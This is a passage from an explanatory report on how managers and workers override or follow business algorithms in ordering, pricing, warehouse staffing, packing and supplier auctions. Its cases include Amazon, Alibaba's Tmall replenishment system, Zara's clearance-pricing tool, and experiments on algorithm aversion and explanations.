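A vendor manager with free override could have corrected the order for white socks every week without anyone learning about the colours. Correcting the data fixed the problem for every product it affected. But a person had to notice that the forecast was strange, and a manager responsible for 100,000 products may not look closely at any of them. Matt Taddy, an Amazon vice president, said at a 2022 conference that machine learning cannot overcome bad data and metrics, according to FreightWaves' *Amazon VP explains how to move past limits of machine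 learning* (2022).

Many vendor managers left the job. Kantrowitz found on LinkedIn that many had become product or program managers at Amazon, who develop new products and services. One former employee told him that some categories had gone from 12 people to three in two years. Amazon (2020), in a post promoting an article by Kantrowitz, said the purpose was to reassign people to new products, not to eliminate jobs. But Bloomberg reported a rare round of layoffs in 2018 and a retail team that was losing ground to Amazon's marketplace, where outside merchants set their own prices and sell with little help from Amazon's staff.

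### A similar dispute over warehouse staffing

The 2026 reporting on overrides at Amazon concerns warehouse staffing rather than ordering. 凤凰网's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Business Insider investigation, reports that Amazon is testing software that plans staffing and recommends moving workers between areas. Many managers ignored the recommendations or asked engineers to turn the system off. According to one internal document, good recommendations were not enough without enforcement, and in another, enforcement was the goal for 2026. Soon after a pilot began, one manager asked for the software to be switched off, and a product manager suspended enforcement within minutes, according to newmoney's *Amazon*, a Greek summary.

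Some of the managers' objections were based on private information. They told colleagues that the software moved people away after a brief dip in parcels, even though volume might recover minutes later, and that it did not account for differences in what individual workers could physically do.

The learning argument is stronger here than for ordering. Customers usually want the same number of socks whether a person or software orders the stock, but the number of parcels a warehouse processes depends on where its workers are. If a manager keeps ten people in an area where the software recommended seven, the data show what ten people achieved, but Amazon can only guess what seven would have achieved. Amazon could still find out by enforcing the software's plan on randomly chosen shifts.

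Amazon disputes the story. A spokesperson told Business Insider that the company is testing the software at a few American sites, that managers still make the final staffing decisions, and that some of the quoted material came from an early planning document that does not reflect how the system works now.

Stricter enforcement may also produce worse data. The internal documents describe warehouses where managers hid working hours by editing time records. Engineers can learn much less from records that managers altered to get around the system than from overrides they entered in it.

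## Alibaba makes the algorithm's order final

Amazon made overrides harder but still allowed them, whereas Alibaba gave an ordering algorithm final authority over part of its range. Within a few years, algorithms were ordering everything that Alibaba itself sells on Tmall, its main shopping platform for brands. Two studies cover the change. Alibaba employed three of the earlier study's four authors and three of the later study's seven.

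### Buyers against algorithms

Alibaba used to give its buyers an algorithm's recommendations, which they were free to override. *AI vs. Human Buyers* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports on a replacement system in which the algorithm's order was final.

Alibaba first tried this in April 2020 at its supermarket chain Freshippo in Shanghai. From August 2020 to November 2021, it ran a longer competition between human and algorithmic buyers at Tmall Mart, its online supermarket, according to *When Retail Buyers Panic, A.I. Keeps Calm*. The article is from Chicago Booth, the business school where the fourth author, Linwei Xin, then taught.

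Making the algorithm's orders final took control away from the buyers and also helped the researchers judge the algorithm's performance. When buyers can override an algorithm freely, a good result may come from the algorithm or from the buyer who corrected it. At Tmall Mart, each product's stock record reflected either the algorithm's decisions or the buyers' decisions, but not both.

Liu and colleagues measured how often products were out of stock and how much inventory the company held. They needed both measures because a retailer can avoid empty shelves by overstocking, or cut inventory by letting products run out. They report that the algorithms did better than the buyers on both.

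How much of this improvement the algorithms caused depends on which products each side managed. Neither the study's abstract nor Chicago Booth's account describes how Alibaba assigned them, or gives the size of the improvement. By the end of the study, the company was giving slow sellers to the algorithms and leaving top sellers with people. Toilet paper and toilet brushes run out at different rates whoever orders them, so comparing groups like these would show little about who was better at ordering. If Alibaba had assigned products at random, any large difference in stockouts could be attributed to the buyers or the algorithms. The trial is good evidence that Alibaba could let algorithms place final orders for 15 months without obvious harm, but weaker evidence that they ordered better than the buyers.

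### Why larger orders could mean emptier shelves

Chinese cities locked down on and off during the trial, and Liu and colleagues saw buyers panic. Larger orders normally lead to fuller shelves, but during the lockdowns the products that people managed had larger orders and also sold out more often. Xin's main explanation is that large orders took longer to arrive when every retailer wanted more stock.

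A supplier can deliver late or deliver only part of an order. Xin gives the example of an order twice the normal size, which might lengthen the lead time (the wait between order and delivery) by 30% and lower the fill rate (the share of the order delivered) by 20%.

Suppose a shop sells 20 units of a product a day and orders 100 every five days. Deliveries take ten days, and each one arrives just as the last unit sells. A worried buyer doubles one order to 200. On Xin's figures, the supplier sends 160 units after 13 days instead of 100 after ten. The shelf is empty for three days and the shop misses 60 sales. If the next order arrives on time two days later, the shop has 220 units when it would normally have 100. The buyer has caused a shortage and a surplus within a week, although demand hasn't changed.

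The shortfall can also encourage the buyer to order too much. Someone who wants 200 units and expects to receive 80% of what they order has a reason to order 250. The supplier then receives orders for 250 when customers want 100, and may order even more from its own suppliers. This is the bullwhip effect, in which swings in demand grow as they move up a supply chain. Liu and colleagues report that the buyers' panic led to it and that the algorithms could reduce it.

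The shop example assumes steady demand, but demand rises when shoppers panic. If Alibaba's buyers were managing the staples that people rush to stock up on, higher demand alone could have caused larger orders and more stockouts, even if the buyers made no mistakes. Xin's mechanism is plausible, but a rush of customers could also explain the reported pattern. A convincing test would compare similar products in the same city and week, with buyers ordering some and the algorithm ordering the rest.

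### Modelling the supplier

Alibaba's algorithms used reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions, often in a simulation, and adjusts towards those that bring better results over time. An early version used data such as page views and social media trends to decide what to order. It treated the retailer as the only decision maker.

A later "multi-agent" version also modeled the supplier. It estimated how long the supplier would take to deliver an order of a given size and how much of it would arrive. For the shop above, such a model could show that an order for 100 keeps the shelf fuller than an order for 200.

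Liu and colleagues combined this with fictitious play, an idea from game theory. Each player assumes that the others will keep behaving as they have on average so far, chooses the best reply, and updates the assumption after seeing what they do. Similarly, a retailer learns from past deliveries how suppliers respond to its orders, and orders accordingly. If suppliers behave differently in a lockdown, the retailer's estimates change too.

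Modelling the supplier addresses a weakness in Amazon's simulations, in which the size of an order had no effect on its delivery time. According to Chicago Booth, the researchers estimated that for goods with daily sales of $10 million, the single-agent version could add $19 million a year to profit, or about 0.5% of annual sales, and the multi-agent version $31 million, or about 0.85%. Modelling the supplier would account for nearly 40% of the larger gain, although both figures are projections.

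### Slow sellers to the algorithm, top sellers to the buyers

By November 2021, algorithms were replenishing more than half of Tmall Mart's products. Chicago Booth's profile of the researcher Linwei Xin gives an adoption rate of over 65% but no date. Alibaba divided the work mainly by how fast products sold. It assigned slow sellers to the algorithms and left top sellers and goods with frequent promotions or price changes to its buyers.

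The argument for giving slow sellers to the algorithm was largely that it saved buyers time. A shop needs to stock products like toilet brushes to offer customers a choice, but they bring in little money, and forecasting their sales is tedious. A Tmall buyer used to manage up to several thousand products. Giving the slow ones to the algorithm cut that number by 70%, so a buyer with 3,000 products would have kept about 900. Alibaba's buyers could then look more closely at the products they still controlled, whereas automation at Amazon left each vendor manager with far more products.

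This argument holds even if the algorithm is no better than a buyer. A buyer who spends only a few seconds on each slow-selling product won't improve the algorithm's order much, and ordering the wrong number of toilet brushes costs little.

Buyers kept promoted goods because ordering them requires coordination with other departments, such as marketing. Xin also told Chicago Booth that suppliers may share inside information that a model cannot capture, and may find it "weird" to have nobody to talk to. Both are reasons to leave decisions with people who have private information, but sales speed is a rough guide to where they have it. New products often sell slowly at first, so a rule based only on sales speed would have given many of them to the algorithm, even though the car-parts retailer's buyers did better than the software on new products.

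The split also fits poorly with the panic-buying result. Xin's example of a fast seller is toilet paper, which people hoard in a crisis. If buyers overreact in lockdowns, leaving fast sellers to them means they overreact on the products where it can do the most damage. Alibaba could have switched control of those products to the algorithm during a lockdown, but neither account mentions this.

### Building inventory logic into the algorithm

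By October 2025 the split had ended. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single algorithm managed replenishment for every product that Alibaba itself sells on Tmall, covering more than 100,000 products in about 20 main warehouses, or over a million combinations of product and warehouse. If each combination comes up for an order every four to seven days, as is typical in the company's data, the algorithm makes between 140,000 and 250,000 decisions a day. Alibaba's buyers could check only a tiny fraction of them.

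A common safeguard against absurd orders is a person who looks at them before they go out. Xie and colleagues instead put some of what that person knows into the way the algorithm calculates an order:

order = max(target − total stock, 0)

This is the base-stock rule from the worked example at the start, with goods on the way counted as stock. The "max" just keeps the order from being negative. With a target of 451 units and 500 already on hand or on order, the shop would buy nothing.

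A neural network sets the target instead. It uses up to 190 pieces of information about each product, including past sales, season, upcoming promotions, the supplier and recent social media trends. The formula then subtracts the stock from that target.

In a standard design, the network produces the order quantity directly. It has to learn by trial and error not to buy more when 500 units are already in a lorry, and a poorly trained network may still order another 200. The formula subtracts the units in transit, so the network mostly has to estimate how much stock the expected sales require. The formula also helps in a shortage, when a buyer who sees an empty shelf may reorder goods that are merely late, because it still counts the late shipment as stock.

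Alibaba added another piece of inventory logic by tying the target to demand. The network produces five weights, and the target is the weighted sum of recent sales, longer-term past sales, a short-term forecast, a longer-term forecast and a constant. The example below uses invented figures for one product.

| Input | Units | Weight | Contribution to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent weekly sales | 110 | 0.5 | 55 |
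| Longer-term weekly sales | 100 | 0.5 | 50 |
| Short-term weekly forecast | 120 | 2 | 240 |
| Longer-term weekly forecast | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Constant | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Target | | | 455 |

With 300 units in stock or on the way, the order is 155. If a promotion raises the short-term forecast to 200 and the weights stay the same, the target rises by 160. For a product that sells ten times as much, the same weights would give a target about ten times as high, which makes it easier for one network to handle products with very different sales volumes.

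Alibaba's older system could not do this. It needed separate models for groups of similar products, partly because patterns learned from bestsellers did not apply well to slow sellers, which have little data. A dedicated team of scientists had to maintain the models. Alibaba had therefore divided products by sales speed among its models as well as between software and buyers.

An order in this form is easier to check than a bare number. Someone who doubts the 155 can see whether the stock count is wrong or the forecast is too high. But the formula does not show why the short-term forecast has a weight of 2, because that weight comes from a large neural network that nobody can easily read.

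Columbia Business School, where the co-author Will Ma teaches, describes the approach as guardrails that force the software to respect basic inventory logic. Xie and colleagues claim less, noting that the network could in principle learn to undo the formula, for example by raising its target whenever stock is high. The structure steers training towards sensible orders but doesn't rule out foolish ones. A firm that wants a guarantee still needs a hard limit, such as blocking any order above 200 units.

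### How much the built-in logic helped

Xie and colleagues trained several versions of the algorithm on 50,000 product histories from 2024 and tested them on 5,000 from early 2025. They measured the share of days that ended with a product out of stock and the turnover time, which is the number of days an average unit stays in the warehouse. A product with 280 units in stock and sales of 14 a day has a turnover time of 20 days.

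Removing both pieces of inventory logic from the version that Alibaba adopted raised the share of days that products were out of stock by 10.1 percentage points and kept units in the warehouse about six days longer. Compared with no added logic, the subtraction alone reduced the stockout rate by about 4 percentage points but made turnover slightly worse. Most of the benefit came from tying orders to demand.

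The training method that Amazon's researchers use benefited far less. Adding the subtraction shortened turnover by about a day and a half and barely changed stockouts. Adding both pieces lengthened turnover by about a day and a half and slightly reduced stockouts. The built-in logic helped most where training was otherwise likely to go wrong, and it does not improve orders in every case.

Part of the reason is that Alibaba's method learns by training a second network to estimate the long-run cost of placing a particular order in a particular situation. In experiments with artificial data, the subtraction kept stock within a narrower range, so the software encountered the same situations more often and learned their costs faster. This saves time as well as money, since one training run on Alibaba's data takes about 24 hours. Each version in the test had only ten runs, and with hundreds, the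 version without built-in logic might have caught up somewhat.

### Results across Tmall

Xie and colleagues report three comparisons from live use.

| Comparison | Products | Turnover time | Stockout rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 pilot, against the remaining imported products | 10% of imported products | 9.53 days shorter | 0.83 points lower |
| April 2025 rollout, against a simulation of the old algorithms | All imported products | 1 day shorter | No clear difference |
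| April 2025 rollout, against a simulation of the old algorithms | 87% of domestic products | 2 days shorter | No clear difference |
| July and August 2025, against the same months in 2024 | Imported products | 20% shorter | Not noticeably worse |

The pilot produced the most impressive results, but its design was the least reliable. The researchers measured how much the pilot products improved and subtracted the change in the other 90%. This controls for anything that affected all imported products equally, such as a general rise in sales. But Alibaba had deliberately picked products with serious inventory problems, and such products tend to improve under any algorithm, for example because excess stock sells when demand recovers.

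The April comparison covers nearly all products, leaving almost none to serve as a control group, so Alibaba simulated what the old algorithms would have done, using that month's actual delivery times. This assumes that suppliers would have delivered just as quickly if the orders had been different. Xin's own account of the lockdowns gives a reason to doubt that, although the effect is probably small in a calm month with orders of similar size.

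Among domestic products, turnover time fell most for the top sellers, by about four days, compared with less than one day for the slowest group. Alibaba had left products like these top sellers to its buyers in 2021. But the gains are relative to older software, which was fairly crude for domestic goods, and not to the buyers.

The 20% year-on-year drop could have many causes. The researchers chose July and August because Tmall has no major promotions then. They treat the result mainly as a sign that the algorithm still performed well when Alibaba retrained it, which the company aims to do every month and a half.

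Assuming an average inventory worth 5 billion yuan, Alibaba estimates that the April rollout reduced stock by 350 million yuan, or 7%. This frees up that money once and saves about 13.3 million yuan a year in the cost of financing the stock. Columbia converts the figures to about $50 million and $1.8 million. Any savings on warehouse space or unsold goods would add to the gain, and the cost of building and running the system would reduce it.

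In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) calls this the clearest public case of a learned system running an entire replenishment operation. He advises treating the results as the company's own evidence, since nobody has audited them independently and the researchers left out details for confidentiality.

### What happened to the buyers

The change from 2021 to 2025 shows that Alibaba came to trust algorithms with top sellers and promoted goods. Better data may partly explain this shift. The newer algorithm takes upcoming promotions as an input, so it can directly account for marketing plans that a buyer once had to consider.

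*DeepStock* does not show that the buyers had been worse at ordering these goods, because it makes comparisons only with earlier algorithms, which already handled the imported and domestic products in the study. Software seems to have taken over ordering the top sellers sometime between the end of the Tmall Mart trial and the 2025 rollout, but neither study measures the effect of that change. The two studies may also cover somewhat different ranges of goods, since the earlier one concerned Tmall Mart and the later one everything that Alibaba itself sells on Tmall.

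Even the algorithm's final authority is less certain for 2025 than for the earlier trial. Xie and colleagues write that the algorithm "manages" replenishment and describe no step at which a buyer approves or changes an order, but they do not say that nobody can. They also do not say who now talks to suppliers, or whether a supplier's warning about a shortage can still affect an order.

The paper does describe people setting goals. Staff set business objectives such as service levels in the company's operating system, and the algorithm's training uses them as weights. The usual calculation needs the cost of a lost sale, which Alibaba finds hard to estimate, so the company gives the algorithm a trade-off between stockout rate and turnover time. In the 2025 tests, one percentage point off the stockout rate was worth about two days of turnover time. Someone who doubled the value of avoiding stockouts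 would raise stock targets across much of Tmall after the next retraining, a larger effect than any buyer had by overriding individual orders.

Liu and colleagues attributed the earlier algorithms' steadiness during the lockdowns to their ability to detect changes in how suppliers behaved. The description of the new system in *DeepStock* does not mention this ability, and its training simulation assumes that each product's orders arrive in full after a fixed time, however large they are. Xie and colleagues found that a simple model that trains well was more useful than a realistic one, and their results in ordinary months support that. But they acknowledge that an algorithm trained this way may hold too little stock when delivery times vary a lot. Alibaba's experience in the pandemic is therefore weak evidence of how its current algorithm would perform in another one.

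## Why managers do not follow recommendations, and whether explanation helps

A company that lets managers override its software's recommendations has to persuade them to follow those recommendations, which is unnecessary when an algorithm has final authority, as at Alibaba. Zara, the Spanish fashion chain, discovered the need for persuasion after introducing a pricing tool that had done well in a pilot test. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) used Zara's records to find out which recommendations managers rejected and what led some managers to accept more.

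### Clearance prices at Zara

Zara holds a clearance sale of about 10 to 12 weeks at the end of each season. One manager per country sets the prices, usually every week, with help from a small committee. Prices can only go down. All the products in a price category, such as basic tops at €19.95, get the same markdown, and two categories that reach the same price must be priced the same until the sale ends.

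Managers used to work from a weekly report that showed sales, stock and how long the stock would last at the current rate. They usually cut a price if the stock would outlast the sale. They also cut prices to merge two categories, which left them with fewer prices to set. Most aimed to sell at least 90% of their stock.

The tool has a different goal, which is to bring in the most revenue over the whole sale, even when that means leaving clothes unsold. It forecasts demand and searches for the prices that would do this within Zara's rules.

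Suppose a country has 100 coats left at €60 and five weeks of the sale to go. At 15 sales a week, the coats would last almost seven weeks, so the old rule calls for a markdown. If a cut to €40 raised sales to 20 a week, every coat would sell and bring in €4,000. At €60 the shops would sell only 75 coats but take in €4,500. The markdown would pay only if each of the 25 leftover coats cost Zara more than €20 to get rid of.

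When Zara tested the tool in two countries in 2008, clearance revenue rose by 5.8%. The company then introduced it gradually elsewhere but let country managers make the final decision, because it considered human oversight important. Managers in countries where Zara owns the stores had to use the tool but could override it. Managers in countries where a franchise company runs all the stores did not have to use it. Zara expected both groups to follow its recommendations anyway, since their incentive pay rose with revenue.

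In the clearance sale of autumn and winter 2010, when Zara operated in 56 countries, managers followed the recommendations less than the company had hoped.

| Manager's decision | Zara's own stores | Franchises |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the recommendation | 61.0% | 46.4% |
| Set a lower price | 22.6% | 38.5% |
| Set a higher price | 16.4% | 15.1% |

Managers often marked down a product when the tool recommended keeping its price. The tool's median recommendation was no change, while the managers' median decision was a cut of about 20%. Managers could see the predicted loss in revenue, because the tool displayed a revenue forecast for its recommended price and recalculated it when they entered a different one. In the coat example, a manager would have cut the price despite seeing the forecast drop from €4,500 to €4,000.

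### Old habits on a new screen

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca found that slow-moving stock was one of the conditions that made managers more likely to deviate from recommended prices. In countries where Zara owned the stores, managers deviated 39% of the time on average, and each extra week that the stock was expected to last raised that chance by 0.9 percentage points. The deviations were also larger for slow-moving stock, and franchise managers showed a similar pattern. One would expect this from managers who were still trying to clear the shelves.

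The number of prices a manager had to set affected the two groups differently. With each additional category in a product group, own-store managers became 2.6 percentage points more likely to deviate, apparently because they handled the extra work by merging categories as before. Franchise managers became 1.5 points less likely to deviate, though the evidence for this was weaker. They seem to have left more of the work to the tool as the workload grew. The researchers suggest that own-store managers, who all set prices at Zara's headquarters, may have felt they had to prove themselves in front of colleagues, but the data are not enough to confirm this.

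Part of the problem was the screen. Zara had modelled it on the old reports, so the stock figures remained prominent, and every week managers still saw the numbers their old rule relied on.

None of this proves that a particular override was a mistake. A manager might have known, for example, that warm weather was about to end coat sales. Unlike the car-parts retailer, Zara did not ignore a random sample of overrides to measure their effect. The best evidence that managers should have followed the tool more often is the 2008 pilot, which covered only two countries and compared using the tool with not using it.

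### A score and something to compare it with

Zara changed the screen twice. Starting with the summer sale of 2011, it showed managers their clearance revenue as a percentage of what the initial stock would have earned at full price. If the 100 coats had sold for €100 each during the season, clearance revenue of €4,500 would give a score of 45, and €4,000 would give 40. A year later, Zara added the manager's score from the same week of the previous year.

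The first change had no clear effect. After the second, franchise managers' adherence rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to own-store managers', which brought the two groups to a similar level. This is probably because a score of 45 means little to a manager who doesn't know that last year's was 48.

Zara changed the screen for everyone at the same time, so no group kept the old one. The researchers compared franchises with managers of Zara's own stores, who also saw the new screen and had helped to design it. If the new screen made those managers follow the tool more too, the true effect on franchises was larger than 9.5 points.

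Adherence changed most among the franchise managers who had followed the tool least. It rose by 15.3 points in the lowest quarter of managers and fell by 4.7 points in the highest. Some of this may be chance, since people with unusually low or high adherence in one season tend to be closer to the average in the next.

By the end of 2013, both adherence and revenue scores had improved overall, although managers still rejected more than 30% of recommendations on average. Zara kept the revenue scores confidential, so the size of the revenue gain is unknown. Simply comparing 2010 with 2013 also cannot separate the effect of better adherence from the effects of changes in fashion or the economy.

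Zara got this improvement without explaining how its algorithm worked. It gave managers a clearer view of the goal and of their own results.

### Aversion and appreciation in experiments

Zara's managers seem to have preferred their old method whether or not they had seen the tool fail. Psychological experiments have focused on how people react after seeing an algorithm make a mistake. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people became less willing to rely on an algorithm after seeing its forecasts, even if they had seen it outperform a person. They called this algorithm aversion.

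In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, the same researchers (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) later reported that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. This may be another reason to limit overrides rather than ban them, as the Chinese vending machine company did. But a slight adjustment may be too small to reflect what the planner knows. In the shop described earlier, a planner limited to changing the forecast of 400 by 5% could have added only 20 units for a promotion worth 80.

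*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which people without special expertise followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The effect weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and among people with forecasting experience. Both conditions apply to a country manager at Zara, who has set prices for years and already has a price in mind. Studies of the general public may therefore overstate how readily professionals follow algorithmic advice.

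Managers may also reject good advice because they overrate their own judgment. In a fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found that people gave too little weight to confident AI predictions, more because they were overconfident in their own information than because they distrusted the AI. If the same is true of planners, they need to see how often their own judgments were right, as well as proof that the software is accurate.

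Agarwal and Moehring calculate that the best policy in their setting would automate the cases where the AI is confident and give people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. This form of exception handling may not transfer well to inventory, because a planner cannot look up next week's sales the way a fact-checker can look up a doubtful claim. People added little to erratic short-term forecasts at the consumer-goods company that sold through a Chinese online retailer.

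### Averaging two forecasts instead of adjusting one

A planner can trust software the right amount on average and still use it badly, by trusting it too little on some products and too much on others. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, asked participants in an online experiment to predict demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm. Participants tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, and they gave their own about the same weight for each product, whether or not they had valuable information the algorithm lacked. This increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

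Suppose the shop's software forecasts four-week sales of 400 units for each of two products. The planner's own forecasts of ordinary demand tend to be 40 units too high. For one product, the planner has no information beyond what is in the software's data. For the other, the planner knows about a promotion that will add 80 sales and is missing from that data. For each product, the planner averages the software's forecast and their own.

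| | No promotion | Promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Software's forecast | 400 | 400 |
| Planner's own forecast | 440 | 520 |
| Average of the two | 420 | 460 |
| Best forecast | 400 | 480 |

The average is 20 units too high for the product without a promotion and 20 too low for the product with one. The planner should have followed the software more closely for the first product and less closely for the second.

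No fixed weighting of the planner's and the software's forecasts is right for both products. A planner who ignored the software would be 40 units too high on each product, while one who always followed it would be 80 units too low on the promoted one. Giving the planner's forecast two thirds of the weight would produce the correct 480 units for the promoted product, but the forecast for the other would be about 27 units too high.

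The solution is to start from the software's 400 and adjust it only for information the software lacks. The planner would add nothing for the ordinary product and 80 for the promoted one.

To do this, the planner has to know whether the software's data includes the promotion. If it does, the forecast is already 480, and adding 80 would raise it to 560. Planners at the European retailer with a machine-learning system made this kind of mistake when they corrected for weather and discounts that the system had already taken into account.

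In their second experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues showed participants which inputs the algorithm used, and prediction error fell by 25%. This method can work even if nobody can see how the algorithm combines those inputs. In a third experiment, they encouraged participants to stop averaging and use only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm, which reduced error by 34%.

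These are large improvements. If averaging raises error by 20% to 61%, removing the habit would cut error by 17% to 38%. The comparison is rough because it combines results from separate experiments, but it suggests both methods removed much of the error that averaging causes. Real planners have a harder task because they may not know whether a supplier's remark calls for an adjustment of 80 units or none.

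### Inputs, reasons and track records

Companies often promise to make their software "transparent". This can mean showing people its inputs, its reasons or its track record, each of which helps with a different problem.

A list of the software's inputs helps planners decide whether it already uses the information they have. The list need not be complete, since few people would read all the many inputs to Alibaba's ordering network. Planners mainly need to know whether the software takes into account events that people are likely to hear about first, such as promotions, competitors' prices and supplier problems.

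Knowing the inputs can also keep managers from counting the same evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) mathematically models a person who has private information, receives an AI's recommendation and may combine the two imperfectly. In the model, the AI's value depends partly on how much it adds to what the person already knows. The person may make the mistake of correlation neglect, which means treating overlapping information as independent. For example, if a planner and the software both forecast high demand because of last week's sales, their forecasts are not two separate pieces of evidence.

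An explanation can make advice more persuasive without helping people tell whether the advice is right. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues paid 257 medical students according to their performance on 3,855 diagnostic decisions. Adding explanations to the AI's advice raised the students' accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was correct and lowered it by 4.6 points when the advice was wrong.

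On those figures, explanations improve accuracy overall if the AI is right more than about 52% of the time. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, the net gain would be about 2.5 points. But explanations reduce accuracy when the AI is wrong, which is when a company most needs a person to notice the mistake. Ordering stock differs from diagnosis, but the same thing could happen with a forecast. For example, "Sales are rising and a holiday is coming" may be a true and convincing explanation for an order that fails to account for a cancelled promotion.

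Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021) compared explaining an AI's predictions with showing people how its earlier predictions turned out. Showing this track record increased trust more reliably. But more trust does not help if people trust the wrong predictions, and neither method did much to improve their performance.

Planners who hear about a forecast only when it goes badly wrong may develop algorithm aversion. A record that covers a thousand orders would let them weigh that mistake against the other forecasts, but it could still mislead them if it combined different types of product. The car-parts retailer's tool did well overall, but buyers had good reason to reject its advice on new products. A more useful record would separate results by type of product and show how the planner's own changes had performed.

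### Packing instructions that workers would not follow

In Alibaba's warehouses, an algorithm tells workers which box to use for an order and in what sequence to pack the items. Like other conventional packing software, it is designed to use the space in the box well. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that workers deviated from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, which increased packing time.

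Some of the workers' departures from the algorithm's instructions were what the researchers call information deviations, in which a worker knows more than the algorithm and finds a better solution. A worker might see, for example, that a jumper folds smaller than its recorded size. Others were complexity deviations, in which a worker is unable or unwilling to carry out the instructions exactly. A dozen items may fit into a box only if each goes in at the right angle, and after two failed attempts a worker may take a larger box.

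The researchers used machine learning to predict which packages workers were likely to move to a larger box, and adjusted the instructions for those packages in advance. In a large field experiment, Alibaba randomly assigned orders to the new algorithm or the old one. Among the packages the model picked out, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%.

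Random assignment makes it very likely that the new instructions caused this saving. The saving applies only to the packages the model picked out, so the average across all packages would be smaller. In a news article, the university where Zhang worked estimated that Alibaba could save more than $2.6 million a year (Olin Business School, *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*, 2020).

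Fewer switches may not explain all of the time saved. The new algorithm prevented about six switches per 100 of these packages, so each switch would have had to waste almost 80% of the time it takes to pack an average package to account for the full 4.5% saving. That is possible if workers had to unpack everything and start again, but the new instructions may also have been easier for workers who would otherwise have struggled on with the original box.

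### When low adherence is a fault in people

High adherence is not worth much as a goal in itself. Alibaba changed its algorithm to suit its workers, but doing the same at Zara would have been a mistake. Zara's managers were also predictable, so a model could have learned that they would mark down slow-selling coats, and the tool could have recommended €40 from the start. Adherence would have gone up, but revenue would probably have gone down.

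Alibaba could also tell more easily than Zara whether deviations were a problem. It could time its packers and learn within minutes that a switch had slowed them down. Zara could see what a coat earned at €40 but not what it would have earned at €60.

Patterns in the overrides can suggest their cause. If one manager overrides far more often than colleagues with similar products, the cause probably lies with the manager, but if many workers independently reject the same kind of instruction, the company should check the software first. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite several cases, including one in the hydropower industry, in which companies improved an algorithm after learning why its users deviated from it. But workers may also share a bad habit, as they apparently did at Zara. A trial like the car-parts retailer's is a more reliable way to find the cause than looking at override patterns.

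Managers may reject even sound recommendations because of how their own performance is judged. Amazon's warehouse managers distrusted its staffing software particularly when it might leave their own area short of workers, according to BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* reports an internal projection that moving workers between areas would save nearly 7 million labour hours and $193 million a year. If Amazon judges managers by the output of their own areas, they have a reason to keep workers whom another area needs more. Better explanations would not change that, but judging managers partly by the whole warehouse's output might. Zara's managers had no such conflict, at least in principle, because their pay depended on the revenue that the tool was designed to increase.

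When people deviate because they know something, a company can often correct the cause, which is better than just predicting the deviation. If workers keep choosing a different box for a jumper because its recorded size is wrong, the company can correct the size, much as Amazon corrected its colour data. It finds such errors only if workers are free to deviate. Olin Business School quotes the packing researchers as wanting AI to support human judgment and discretion rather than replace them. Their algorithm depended on that discretion, because it learned where the old instructions failed from the cases in which workers chose another box.

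## Choosing suppliers and negotiating with them

Suppliers, unlike goods, may change their behaviour when software takes over a decision. A supplier can refuse an offer, quote a higher price or leave a problem out of its paperwork, and its choices may depend on whether it thinks it is dealing with a person.

### Who decides at each step

Sourcing is the work of finding suppliers and agreeing terms with them. Companies hand some of its steps to AI more readily than others. Most of the table below draws on practices described in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation*, which reports on three years of research at dozens of organisations.

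| Step | Question | Who usually decides |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Which suppliers might do? | Buyers, sometimes with AI search tools |
| Qualification | Which of them meet the requirements? | The department that needs the goods sets the requirements, and buyers check suppliers against them |
| Bidding | What does each supplier offer? | Suppliers set their bids, and software may run the auction |
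| Negotiation | What will each side concede? | Buyers for large contracts, a chatbot for some small ones |
| Award | Who gets the contract? | A manager, or a scoring rule that people set in advance |
| Review | Is the supplier good enough to keep? | Buyers, sometimes after an alert from software |
| Termination | Should the contract end? | Buyers and managers |

In online auctions at Walmart and the Danish shipping company Maersk, the winning supplier gets the contract and nobody may reopen the negotiation. People determine much of the result beforehand, even though the software appears to make the final decision. Walmart's managers decide how much weight to give price, quality, service, sustainability and other criteria, and the bidding software ranks suppliers accordingly.

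The person who chooses the scoring weights can influence a contract award more than anyone who watches the auction. Suppose supplier A scores 90 for quality and 70 for price, while supplier B scores 60 and 90. If price counts for 70% of the total and quality for 30%, B wins by 81 to 76. If those weights are reversed, A wins by 84 to 69, and B would lose even with a perfect price score.

Buyers also help decide whether to hold an auction. Walmart requires them to consider automating every negotiation but lets them opt out if they document their reasons. This restricted override applies to the negotiation method, not to a particular price. Maersk required each buyer to hold a minimum number of auctions a year but let buyers and department heads choose suitable purchases. Under Amazon's automation targets, every override counted against managers, whereas a Maersk buyer who had met the minimum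 could keep an unsuitable purchase out of the auctions without penalty.

### Why savings are hard to measure

A buyer knows the price when signing, but late deliveries and poor quality may take months to appear. Even the saving on price depends on what the company compares it with. Maersk reports savings of 7% to 8% over manual negotiation on about $1 billion of spending a year, but companies often change other things when they automate negotiation, so part of the saving may come from those changes.

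Walker's Shortbread, a Scottish baked-goods company, used to ask one or two rival suppliers for prices and then renegotiate with its existing supplier. Under its new system, it invites more companies to qualify and makes the existing supplier compete with them in an auction. The number of qualified suppliers doubled in some categories, and the company saved between 1.5% and 7%. It might have achieved part of that saving without any software if its buyers had telephoned twice as many suppliers.

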